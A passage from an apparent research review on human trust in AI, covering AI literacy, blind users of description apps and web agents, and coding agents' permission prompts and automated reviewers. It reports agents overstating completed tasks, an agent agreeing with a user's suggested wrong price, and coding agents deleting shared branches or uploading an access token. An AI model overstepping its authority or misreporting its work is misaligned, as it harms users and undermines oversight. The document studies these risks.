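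The evidence on understanding is clearer. Experts averaged 51% on questions about their own work and novices 22%, and the only two people who recognised the flaw or deliberately avoided it were expert data scientists. But expertise helped only those who applied it to the task. Three of the eight experts scored zero, including one who handed the task to several agents and ran out of time before looking at the result. The study's measure of expertise also included how often people did such work with AI, so it does not fully separate subject knowledge from experience with the tool.

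People who had said beforehand that they trusted AI with such tasks were more confident in their work afterward, but their work was no more complete or valid than anyone else's.

### What literacy teaching would have to train

A course on AI could start by having doctors practise finding errors in realistic advice, then telling them what they missed. The exercise would have to mix good and bad advice, because otherwise doctors could do well just by being suspicious. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 recommendations are wrong. A doctor who rejects 80% of the wrong ones and 40% of the sound ones avoids 40 errors but also rejects 380 good recommendations. A second doctor who rejects 60% of the wrong ones and 5% of the sound ones avoids 30 errors and rejects about 48 good recommendations. The first doctor would score higher on a test containing only bad advice, even though the second is much better at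 telling good advice from bad.

Learners would also need to check claims against the evidence, which takes more than careful reading. Ma and colleagues gave their participants a flawed analysis to review without AI. Most noticed the errors visible in the text, and 70% objected that the analysis had wrongly left some people out. But nobody noticed that the text discussed a negative relationship when there was almost none in the numbers. Asking the AI to check itself was no substitute, as two participants had agents review the main task and both handed in complete work with the hidden flaw still in it.

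Medical schools have begun to teach some of this. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year students attend a lecture on AI's abilities and limits, then practice using a chatbot. In exercises like this, students could write down their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. They could then compare the two, and a teacher could see when a student had given up a correct diagnosis after seeing the AI's.

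*Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (Haritz, Krone and Liebig, 2026) proposes that schools make calibrated trust an explicit goal of AI literacy, which the European Union's AI Act also addresses. Pupils would sort animal cards by hand, draw their sorting rules as a decision tree, and then program the tree, explaining how it works as they go. This should teach them how a machine reaches its answers, but nobody has shown that it would help them judge particular answers better. ChatGPT users who rated their technical understanding higher tended to be slightly more overconfident, so the proposal needs a test that measures pupils' judgement as well as their knowledge.

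Better teaching will achieve little if people have no time to use what they learn. *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (2026), a study of professionals using AI, argues that employers who rely on AI literacy make workers compensate for badly designed work. It says organisations should decide with their staff which judgements to leave to people and who should check the AI's work. In the study by Ma and colleagues, the participants who best understood their work had finished less than half as much as the others when time ran out. Employers discourage people from checking an AI's work if they train them to do it but then judge them by how much they finish.

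## Blind people who rely on AI to describe what they cannot see

Apps such as Be My AI and Seeing AI turn a photograph into a written description, which screen reader software converts into speech or braille. Unlike a doctor who doubts an AI's diagnosis and can go back to the patient's notes, a blind person who asks an AI what is printed on a medicine bottle often has nothing to check the answer against.

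A blind person may be able to use such an app without being able to check its answers. AbilityNet's *The delicious irony at the heart of trusting AI* describes how its blind author tried to read a survey about trust in AI. A test meant to keep bots off the page kept rejecting him, probably because he uses a keyboard instead of a mouse, so he asked an AI tool to summarise the page. He calls the summary accurate, and it may well have been, but he couldn't open the page to compare the two.

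### Trust that varies with the stakes

Three recent studies from the United States examine when blind and low-vision people rely on these tools. *Say It My Way* (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues, 2026) followed 11 blind people who used Be My AI in a laboratory and then for ten days in daily life. It draws on 418 of their conversations with the tool and on interviews afterwards. *More Than Just Access* (Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter, 2026) draws on interviews with 19 people, and *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (Sakib, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) on interviews with six. Dey and Akter worked on both interview studies, so their participants may overlap. Both studies chose people who already used AI, which leaves out anyone who tried it and gave up.

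People in all three studies trusted AI less when a mistake would have worse consequences. One of Sakib and colleagues' participants would double-check medicine but didn't care whether a can held Coke or Pepsi. Users of Be My AI trusted it with food and clothing but asked a sighted person about medication. Dey and colleagues' participants let AI draft emails but preferred a person's help with medical or financial information.

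Trust was also lower for questions about location. One participant would not use Be My AI in the street because it would distract her from her surroundings. The app tended to give positions within the photograph, such as "top left of the image", which are hard to use for someone who can't see the frame. Some participants wanted directions relative to their own hand or body instead.

A user can know how much harm an error would cause without knowing how likely an error is. One participant trusted the app to read packaging because she assumed it would not invent information. A few had no easy way to check the app's answers about microwave control panels and washing-machine knobs, and accepted wrong ones. Participants judged most of their conversations successful, but an error nobody noticed would be counted as a success.

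### Blaming the photograph

When an app gives a wrong answer, blind users often assume that they took a bad picture. One participant in Sakib and colleagues' study blamed poor lighting or the wrong distance, saying, "It's garbage in, garbage out." The researchers call this self-blame bias. Six interviews cannot show how common it is, and users who blame the picture are sometimes right. In the Be My AI diaries, conversations often failed because the photograph left out the text or made it unreadable, and taking more photographs solved the problem in 66% of those cases. A blind user often can't tell whether the error came from the photograph or from the app's reading of it.

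Blind users who blame themselves for an app's mistakes can come to trust it too much. Suppose an app gives ten wrong answers in 100, and a user notices them all but blames six on their own photography. The user will think the app is wrong 4% of the time. Even if all six photographs were bad, 4% is the wrong figure to act on, because the next photograph may be no better. The F-16 pilots who blamed hardware for Auto-GCAS's faults similarly kept their trust in its software.

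The habit extends beyond photographs. *Finding the Signal in the Noise* (2026), a study of technical support for blind people, quotes a participant who followed an AI's instructions for fixing a screen-reader setting. When nothing happened, the participant repeated the steps two or three times, "thinking maybe I missed something".

An app could help by telling the user that the label is blurred or cut off. Users of Be My AI asked for this kind of guidance but mostly got general advice, such as holding the camera steady.

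### Ways of checking an answer

Users can most easily check an answer by comparing it with what they already know. When Be My AI gave "February 2024" as the expiry date on a bag of salad, the participant knew the bag couldn't be that old, but would probably have missed an error of a week. Dey and colleagues point out that people mostly ask about things they don't know, so they have the least to compare an answer with when they most need to check it. Testing the AI on a familiar object first has a similar weakness, because an app that correctly identifies every tin in the kitchen may still misread a medicine dose.

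Many users check an answer by asking a second AI or photographing the object again. One participant in Sakib and colleagues' study takes three or four pictures from different angles and believes the answer if it comes back as "bottle" three times. New angles help with glare, but not if the model regularly mistakes that kind of object for a bottle. A different model may not help either, because it may make the same mistakes. Suppose two AIs each misread 5% of labels. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on one label in 400. If half of each AI's errors come from smudged print that misleads both in the same way, they give the same wrong answer on about one label in 40, which makes their agreement much weaker evidence than it seems.

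Touch is a more independent check on the AI's description, because the camera's errors don't affect it. Users of Be My AI checked directions by walking to an object and feeling for it. One who used her cane to find a door called the process "all trial and error". But touch can't confirm a colour or a price, and reaching for something can knock over a hot drink. A barcode scanner is also fairly independent, since it looks up a product's code instead of interpreting its appearance. One participant scans a can first and then checks whether the AI also describes it as beans. The barcode won't give the expiry date, though.

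The last resort is usually a sighted person, such as a friend or a volunteer on a video call. Dey and colleagues note that a person can look again, admit to being unsure and take responsibility for a mistake. But someone has to be available, and the user may have to show a medical letter to a stranger or ask a relative for another favour.

Checks that take a sighted person seconds could take minutes for participants in *Finding the Signal in the Noise*, who described carrying out each instruction, waiting for the screen reader and often retracing their steps to make sure that nothing had broken. By the rule for when checking is worthwhile, a check that takes three times as long is justified only if errors are three times as likely or three times as harmful, so blind users may be right to skip a check that a sighted person should make.

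### Explanations that do not depend on sight

Designers often try to help users judge how much to trust a model by showing how it reached its answer. A common method is a heatmap, which colours the parts of an image that most influenced the model. A radiologist can then check whether the coloured area contains a lump. Blind users cannot make this kind of check, even if the heatmap is put into words, because being told that "the answer came from the upper left" does not let them see what is there.

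Spoken uncertainty is a more promising substitute. Dey and colleagues recommend that tools announce when they have low confidence, have failed or are still working. Users already listen for hesitant wording, but this can mislead them. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) reports an experiment in which one participant thought the description of a graph was very reliable because it did not contain words like "perhaps", although it was among the descriptions with the most factual errors. With a single confidence score for a whole paragraph, the listener would also not know which sentence was wrong.

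Chen and colleagues instead looked for disagreement between models. Their 15 blind and low-vision participants listened for unreliable claims in descriptions of nine difficult images. Each participant got a single description for three images and a list of nine descriptions from three models for another three. For the remaining three, software combined the nine descriptions into one and summarised where they agreed and disagreed. The table gives totals for all participants and leaves out subjective claims.

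| | One description | List of nine | Combined, with summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or speculative claims correctly flagged | 18 | 69 | 91 |
| Sound claims wrongly flagged | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Average rating of reliability, out of 7 | 5.8 | 4.8 | 3.9 |

With the summary, participants flagged about five times as many bad claims as with one description, and a smaller share of their suspicions were mistaken. Most found the list too much to take in by ear.

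It is less clear whether participants' trust became better calibrated. The researchers picked images that were likely to produce errors, so lower trust was appropriate, but without easy images they could not test whether participants still trusted good descriptions. One participant flagged a correct detail about Romania because only some of the models had mentioned it. The summary also can't reveal an error that all the models share, and may make it more convincing. One participant said she felt "pretty secure" about points on which all the models agreed.

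Citing sources helps a user check an AI system's answer only if the user can read those sources. *Beyond Alternative Text* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about scientific documents and keeps the original file, along with the descriptions and data behind each answer. The paper acknowledges that opening these records may not be a practical way for a blind reader to check an answer. If the answer is about a graph, opening the original file only returns the reader to a graph they cannot see.

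Participants in Sakib and colleagues' study preferred to question the AI. One gave the example of asking whether a shirt was really red and being told that, on a closer look, it was maroon. But a model may change its answer just because the user sounds doubtful. When Be My AI gave the price of a dog bed as $699.90, a participant asked whether the tag actually said $69.99, and the app agreed. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues could not tell whether the app had examined the photograph again. Asking "What is the price?" in a new conversation would be a better test, because the question doesn't suggest an answer.

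Touch can also let people explore an image or a map for themselves. *Beyond Being Accurate* (Kim, Oskiper and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on ImageExplorer, which lets blind people explore a picture by touch in several layers. Its users became more sceptical of the AI's errors than when they only read captions. *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* (Liu, Dua and colleagues, 2026) presents a map that people explore on a laptop's trackpad. A hum grows louder as the finger nears a building, and the trackpad vibrates when the finger reaches it. If the AI says the theatre is to the northeast, the user can move a finger that way to check.

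The 14 people who tried the map used it to check spoken directions by touch, but the study did not measure how many errors they caught. In an earlier test, the AI correctly answered 83% of 393 questions, and at least 95% of those about direction and distance from the user's finger. The map and the AI use the same geographic data, so users can catch mistakes in the AI's description of the map by touching it, but they cannot detect a building missing from the data this way.

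Another approach is to make answers about location more accurate to begin with. *NaviNote* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a phone's camera and an earlier scan of a public square to locate a person to within a metre. With this system, 14 of 16 blind and low-vision people reached their destination, compared with six using a baseline system. The system also plays notes that other blind people have left at specific spots, which gives users a source of information other than the AI. But someone has to scan each place in advance.

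### When the AI acts for the user

A user who doubts a description can take another photograph, but it is harder to check an AI agent that fills in a form or buys a ticket. *Navigation Alone Is Not Enough* (2026) observes that actions on the web often alter a page before the user can inspect the result. Sakib and colleagues add that a mistake in the second step of a ten-step task can lead to a purchase or a sent message that calling a volunteer afterwards won't undo.

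An agent's report that it has finished a task also needs checking. In *Morae*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) studied four blind or low-vision people who used a web agent for a week. The agent reported that it had completed 484 tasks, but only 189 were correct. It had failed at 113. In the other 182, the user had left something open, such as the date of a flight, or several options fitted the request, and the agent went ahead without asking. For instance, when a user asked it to buy the cheapest sparkling water, it picked one of several that cost the same. Interviews suggested that users never knew they had a choice in 95% of these 182 cases.

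An agent can report truthfully that it bought the cheapest water and still leave out something the user would have wanted to know. Kim and colleagues found a similar problem with descriptions of 3D models. Ten blind and low-vision people questioned a researcher who played an AI and read from scripts, then built clay copies from the answers. The descriptions gave them a general impression but not enough detail to specify a change, because doing so depended on features they hadn't known to ask about.

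Newer agents also make mistakes that are hard to notice without sight. In *Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), eight blind people gave an agent 1,258 commands over three weeks. The agent ran on GPT-5, a 2025 model, and fully completed 52.5% of the commands. In one case it chose the option to save a document as a PDF but never pressed the final "Save" button. In another it wrongly reported that Word had no setting for custom margins. Participants avoided tasks such as banking, so the figure covers only tasks they were willing to delegate. Current models would probably do better, but users would still need a way to find the remaining failures.

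Peng and colleagues built Morae, an agent that pauses when the user has a choice to make. It plays a distinct sound for each kind of action and confirms the result. Ten blind and low-vision people tried it alongside two other agents, doing nine tasks with each.

| | Morae | OpenAI's Operator | The agent Morae was built on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of nine | 5.5 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| Average time per task | 129 seconds | 87 seconds | 56 seconds |
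| Awareness of results, out of 7 | 6.4 | 4.6 | 2.6 |

The pauses took time, and Morae did not always pause in the right place. In a separate test, it paused at about 70% of the points where it should have asked, and about 40% of its pauses were unnecessary or too early.

The comparison with Operator also shows that people who depend on an AI partner must be able to check its claims in a form they can use. Operator worked in a remote browser and streamed pictures of it to the user, which a sighted person could watch but a screen reader could not read. Morae worked in the user's own browser, where a blind user could check a form field by field with a screen reader before submitting it. Sighted people can need this too. One of the ten participants used Polish commands to operate a website in Chinese, and a sighted person who reads no Chinese would have depended just as much on the agent's account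 of what it had done.

### Independence and exposure to error

Blind users accept some of this risk because the alternative is often to wait for help or go without. In Peng and colleagues' interviews, the four participants completed 40% of tasks with the agent and 25% with only a screen reader, and were about five times faster with the agent. Dey and colleagues' participants valued asking family and friends for routine help less often. They also liked keeping some private matters from other people, though this meant showing them to a company instead. One participant said "convenience kind of wins" to explain why they had grown less wary of photographing things like cards.

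A blind software professional quoted in *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) used to have to ask colleagues in design reviews to describe everything on the screen and everything missing from it. With AI, this person can ask whether a particular feature exists and criticise the design directly. An AI error could lead to an embarrassing criticism, but without AI this person might not offer any.

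Users also want a say in how much they hand over to an AI agent. One participant in a study by Kodandaram and colleagues said, "I want it to ask me before clicking something important." Another did not always want the agent to do the whole task, and others wanted it to explain an unfamiliar program so that they could learn to use it themselves.

Most people in these studies manage the risk by asking AI about small matters and people about serious ones. Dey and colleagues point out that this depends on users being able to tell in advance which questions will turn out to be serious. Someone with a peanut allergy who asks what is in a jar may not think of it as a medical question until the app fails to mention peanuts. Dey and colleagues want AI tools to offer a more cautious mode for high-stakes questions, and call for enforceable accessibility standards across AI products. Those standards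 should test whether blind people can both operate a tool and catch its mistakes.

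## Programmers and coding agents: from approving each step to automated review

Programmers can check an AI agent's work more easily than most people can. Unlike the blind people who tried OpenAI's Operator, they can read a command before the agent runs it. They can also run the finished code to see whether it works. But an agent can ask for approval dozens or hundreds of times a day, and few people read that many requests carefully.

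### What a coding agent does and what it asks

A coding agent is a language model that can act on a computer. The programmer describes a task, such as fixing a bug, and the agent searches the project's files, edits them, runs tests, reads the error messages and tries again. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In a typical session, the person gave about four instructions, and the agent took around ten actions in response to each. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it.

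Some actions are hard to undo. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists examples from the company's incident log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code repository. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Each agent was working on the user's task but went further than the user intended.

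Permission prompts are supposed to let users stop a coding agent's harmful actions before they happen. Claude Code's original default was to show the user the proposed action and ask for approval before running a command or changing a file. To answer well, the user has to work out what the action would do and whether they asked for it. Suppose a programmer tells the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning the copies on their own laptop, and the agent proposes a command that deletes the branches their colleagues share. The programmer can prevent the damage only by noticing that the command refers to the shared branches.

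### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

Users can also turn the prompts off and let the agent run. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did it in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work an agent does between one instruction and the next.)

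Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which people stop approving each step and instead watch for trouble. That would be a sensible way to calibrate trust. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to correct the agent or supply missing technical context, which gives this interpretation some support.

Habit could produce similar figures. Everyone started with approval prompts on, so anyone who disliked them would appear to grow more trusting as soon as they changed the setting. A user who has turned off the prompts can no longer reject an action, so some of the extra interruptions may replace rejections. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the product more from the start, since they kept using it.

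The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users leave the agent alone in more than 90% of turns. That could be too little intervention or too much, depending on how many turns needed it. To tell whether users are calibrating their trust or acting out of habit, researchers would need to know whether they interrupt when the agent is about to make a mistake, and whether they keep approval prompts on for riskier work.

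Less reassuringly, the study also found that among agents other companies had built on Anthropic's models, a person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. If people checked according to risk, one would expect the opposite. But complex tasks have too many steps for anyone to approve them all, and experienced users probably do more complex tasks.

### A planted dangerous command

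Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users were approving 97% of permission prompts by August 2026, but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for whole tasks.

An approval rate of 97% does not prove that people are careless, because a careful person would also approve 97% of commands if that many were harmless. And people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach rather than because they found a mistake. Still, they can judge a plan from their own knowledge of what they want, while judging a single command means assessing a technical detail that they have usually left to the agent.

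To measure how well people check commands, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, so approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. An automated reviewer, a separate AI system that judges each action before the agent takes it, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

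Anthropic also gives the number of commands that only one of the two caught, from which the rest of this table follows.

| | Reviewer blocked it | Reviewer allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Together they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, so the testers added almost nothing to the automated review.

Testers also got worse during a session, catching about 17% of dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The reviewer's rate stayed the same. Anthropic calls the general problem approval fatigue, meaning that people who click "approve" over and over stop paying attention. It resembles the automation bias of doctors who accept a flawed diagnosis. Part of the decline may be reasonable, though, because someone who has seen 50 harmless prompts has some evidence that dangerous ones are rare. By the rule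 for clean records, the true rate could still be as high as 6%.

### When reading a prompt is worth the time

A check saves p × d × L on average, where d is the chance that it catches an error, and the experiment gives two values for d. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous (p) and would cause the loss of 1,000 minutes of work (L). With the testers' d of 0.136, each check saves 0.136 minutes, or about 8 seconds. With the automated reviewer's d of 0.89, it saves about 53 seconds. For a tester late in a long session, when d is 0.05, it saves 3 seconds, hardly enough time to read the command.

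However, the share of dangerous commands a programmer catches (d) depends on effort. A programmer who spent 20 seconds on each command and caught 90% of the dangerous ones would save an average of 54 seconds per command, well over twice the time spent. The experiment is therefore evidence only against hurried approval. But reading 100 commands a day this carefully would take 33 minutes, nearly all of it spent on harmless commands.

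Once an automated reviewer has checked a command, a person's check is worth much less. The testers caught only 6 of the 1,053 commands that the reviewer would have let through. At that rate, the extra check saves about a third of a second per command when the loss is 1,000 minutes. If the loss were a million minutes, as it might be for a company's main customer database, the check would save nearly six minutes. This fits Anthropic's advice that people should still review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A person who knew the stakes were high would presumably also catch more than the testers did.

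### How far to believe the comparison

Anthropic was testing its own product and benefits if people approve of the result. The company reports that business customers who adopted the automated reviewer submit about 25% more code changes. An outside group that chose its own dangerous commands might have found a smaller gap between people and the reviewer.

The testers were also not working on their own projects. They lost nothing if they approved a destructive command, so by the checking rule they had little reason to read closely. But they knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which may have made them more careful than usual. Programmers protecting their own work might do better than 13.6%, but they would have to do much better to match 89%.

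Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those where users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. Users had chosen their own settings, so those who chose automated review may have worked differently in other ways. Another limitation is that an AI model graded the harm.

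The case for automated review is stronger because many programmers were not reading the permission prompts anyway, so it gives them a check they didn't have. About 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands (instructions to the computer's operating system), and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks off.

The reviewer still makes mistakes. In the earlier engineering post, Anthropic reported that the reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The reviewer also blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, that means about four false alarms for every dangerous action. Pilots learned to ignore warnings that were mostly false, but here the agent usually responds to a false alarm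 by trying again, without interrupting the programmer.

In most of the misses, the reviewer recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a request to tidy up a proposed change does not give the agent permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Better knowledge of code would not solve this problem, because the reviewer has to work out what the user meant.

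The design partly accounts for such errors. The reviewer compares an action with the user's request without seeing the agent's explanation, so a persuasive excuse cannot sway it. When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent can look for a safer way or ask the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand again. Anthropic made this the default for individual and team subscribers in August, and announced in October that it would extend the arrangement to most of its other Claude apps.

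### How much faster programmers think they are

People also have to decide whether an agent is worth using at all, and their impressions can mislead them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. In the first half of 2025, 16 programmers did 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid the use of AI.

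Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they thought it had cut the time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

Willison, a programmer, wrote in a blog post of the same title that he thought the trial's participants were still learning to use the tools, since more than half had never used the main one. Nate Rush, one of the researchers, replied that other studies had found gains among people with no more experience with the tools. He thought at least five factors had probably contributed to the result. For example, the participants accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and they already knew their projects so well that the AI had less to add.

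The tools have changed a great deal since then, so the 19% is now history. METR started a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks, but METR (2026) concluded in February that the results were not reliable. Estimates of the change in time were:

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
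| Follow-up, 10 returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, 47 new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The main problem was that programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Leaving out a task like that, which would have shown a time saving of 90%, made AI look less useful than it was. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. Some programmers ran several agents at once or did something else while an agent worked, so they could not say how long any one task had taken.

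METR thinks AI probably did speed programmers up by early 2026, but its data are weak evidence of how much. The programmers' reluctance to work without AI shows how heavily they had come to rely on it, but participants in 2025 had also believed AI was saving them time.

### Twice the output and fewer human readers

A company's records avoid some of these problems because nobody has to give up AI for the study. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 programmers at a software firm that had set out to double its output with AI. The firm counted pull requests, which are proposed changes to its code. In April 2026 active programmers submitted, on average, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. By comparing programmers who used AI with their coworkers in the same month, He and colleagues attributed a roughly 1.5-fold increase to AI. The rest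 of the increase occurred among all programmers at once, so the data can't show how much of it was due to AI.

The share of changes that undid an earlier one did not rise, so there was no sign of a sudden fall in quality. But programmers undo a change only after somebody notices a problem, and the share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

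These percentages understate the shift because the number of changes had also risen, to 3.1 times its earlier level. For every 100 changes the firm had once handled, about 11 of them without a human reviewer, it now handled 310, about 99 of them without one. Human reviews had also become more cursory, as the share of changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%.

This looks more like reliance under the pressure of a heavier workload than growing trust. Each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle. Changes labelled as AI-written were about as likely to get a human review as other changes by the same author in the same month. If reviewers had cut back because they found AI's code reliable, they would have skipped reviewing it more often than code written by people. He and colleagues warn that their measures would miss outages, hidden defects and code that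 is hard to maintain.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects at 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. People reviewed AI-assisted changes less often than other changes, with a typical gap of 8.1 percentage points. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for AI-assisted changes and to 46% for other changes.

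People who have less time for review need to know where to look. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten coding models worked through long series of requests on the same code. The most common first failure was carrying out the request but breaking something that had worked before. Other AI models labelled the failures and assigned 37% to 55% of first failures to this category, depending on the model tested. A programmer who tries only the new feature will miss such damage. Tests for the older features can catch it, if they exist and the agent has not changed them.

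Knowing the task also helps people direct an agent. In its study of expertise, Anthropic found that sessions ended in verified success, such as passing tests, 15% of the time when the user seemed to be a novice and 28% to 33% of the time when the user seemed to have at least intermediate knowledge. Expertise meant knowledge of the particular task, so an accountant who couldn't program could be an expert at a script for reconciling accounts. But Claude judged both the user's expertise and the outcome from the same transcript, so a session that went well may have made the user look more knowledgeable.

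### When the partner changes

An agent may change after a programmer has got to know it. In early 2026 Claude Code users complained that the agent had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes. On 4 March the company reduced how long the agent reasoned by default. On 26 March it introduced a bug that made the agent keep losing its earlier reasoning in some sessions. On 16 April it added an instruction to be brief, which made the agent's code worse. Anthropic had reversed or fixed all three by 20 April.

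The underlying models had not changed, so even a careful record kept under the model's name would have mixed results from different partners. The company's tests did not reproduce the problems at first, and both human and automated reviewers had missed the bug. The users were right, although METR's programmers had been wrong about their speed. It may be easier to notice that a familiar tool has got worse than to guess how long a task would have taken without it.

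A programmer who checked ten tasks a day would need 30 working days to collect 300 error-free results, enough to put an upper bound of about 1% on the agent's error rate. Claude Code got worse three times in a period of about that length.

Updates that improve an AI can also cause trouble. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied this in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, using a game in which online workers and an AI sorted boxes as defective or sound. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a correct answer from the AI and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could instead have the correct answer computed, which earned nothing. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its mistakes followed a pattern, such as always getting blue squares wrong, so workers could learn when to rely on it.

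Halfway through the 150 rounds, some workers got a new version that was right 85% of the time but made mistakes on different boxes. They did worse than they would have with the old version until they learned the new pattern of mistakes.

For example, suppose a worker sees 100 boxes and knows exactly which 20 the old version gets wrong. The worker accepts the other 80 answers and earns 320 cents. The new version makes only 15 mistakes, but all of them are among the 80 boxes on which the worker trusts it. A worker who carries on as before accepts 65 right answers, which earn 260 cents, and 15 wrong ones, which lose 240. That leaves 20 cents, although the AI has improved. If the 15 mistakes had instead been among the original 20, the worker would still have earned 320 cents, and could have earned 340 by learning which five boxes were now safe.

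Bansal and colleagues call an update compatible if the new version is right wherever the old one was right and the user trusted it. Developers seldom aim for this. Using data about reoffending, loan defaults and hospital deaths, the researchers compared models trained on 200 cases with better ones trained on 5,000. The better models were right on only 40% to 76% of the cases that the weaker models got right. The researchers could train models to keep more of these correct answers and, up to a point, lose little accuracy.

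Language models have the same problem. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared older and newer versions of small open models. In one programming test set, each newer version failed 17 to 40 of the 121 to 296 problems that the older one had solved. No single warning sign, such as low confidence, reliably predicted these failures. Larger models may have fewer of them, but *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) found regressions when a newer version of Google's Gemini Flash judged search results. The rate was 4.8% with one set of instructions and 11.5% with another, so an update that suits one team may disrupt another.

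Users don't reliably adjust their trust when a system changes. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites one study in which people often kept trusting a system after an update made it worse, and another in which simply telling them that the model had changed helped repair trust after a failure. Such a notice is easy to give, but it doesn't identify which tasks now need checking. A team could learn more by keeping a set of its own past tasks, including some that the agent used to get right, and running each new version on them before adopting it.

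The automated reviewer needs the same treatment, because its maker keeps revising it too. Its 89% figure comes from the version Anthropic tested in 2026, on commands Anthropic chose. A programmer who stops reading prompts because of that figure is relying on later versions to perform equally well.

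## Teams of several people and several AI agents

A programmer who works with one coding agent has to decide how far to trust one partner. If five people share four agents, the team has 20 such judgments to make, and more if people judge each agent task by task. Researchers have paid less attention to such groups than to pairs. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* cites a 2026 review by Hughes and Habli of 53 experiments on human-AI teams. Nearly half of the experiments studied an assistant that worked with one person and acted only when asked.

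### What changes when a team grows

In a larger team, it is harder to tell who made a mistake. Suppose one agent summarises a customer's complaint, a second agent drafts a reply from the summary, and an employee approves it. The reply promises a refund that the firm doesn't offer. Perhaps the summary left out the date of purchase, or the second agent misread the refund policy, or the employee approved the reply without reading it. If each of the three steps independently introduces an error 5% of the time, about 14% of replies will be wrong. Someone who sees only the replies may blame the second agent for all the errors.

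Each person also has less evidence about each agent, because they divide their work among several. Colleagues can make up for this by pooling what they know. If five people have each had 60 tasks without an error from the same agent, the upper bound on its error rate is about 5% based on one person's tasks, but about 1% based on all 300. This works only if they all report their own experience. If four of them are repeating what the fifth told them, the team's five recommendations are based on only 60 tasks.

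Yang and Shi (2023), in *TIP*, proposed a mathematical model of trust in teams of several people and several robots. In the model, a person's trust in a robot depends on direct experience with it and indirect experience through teammates. *Trusting AI Teammates*, a chapter of a 2022 US National Academies report on human-AI teams, likewise argues that trust depends on reputation and gossip. Gossip can be wrong, as when F-16 pilots heard that the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto-GCAS) had failed to save an aircraft that did not have the system.

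Good teams also learn who knows what, so members can take each question to the right colleague. Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, point out that this is harder with AI. People interpret a colleague's mistake in light of that colleague's reputation, role and responsibilities. An AI system usually has none of these, so its mistakes are harder to interpret.

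### Thirty teams that moved blocks

Chung and colleagues studied 30 teams, each with two people and two software agents. The people searched for blocks of a target colour and told the agents to carry them to a drop zone. Each team completed 10 trials. The researchers compared three pairings of agents: both 100% reliable, one 100% and one 50% reliable, and both 50% reliable. After every trial, participants rated their trust in each teammate and in the team as a whole.

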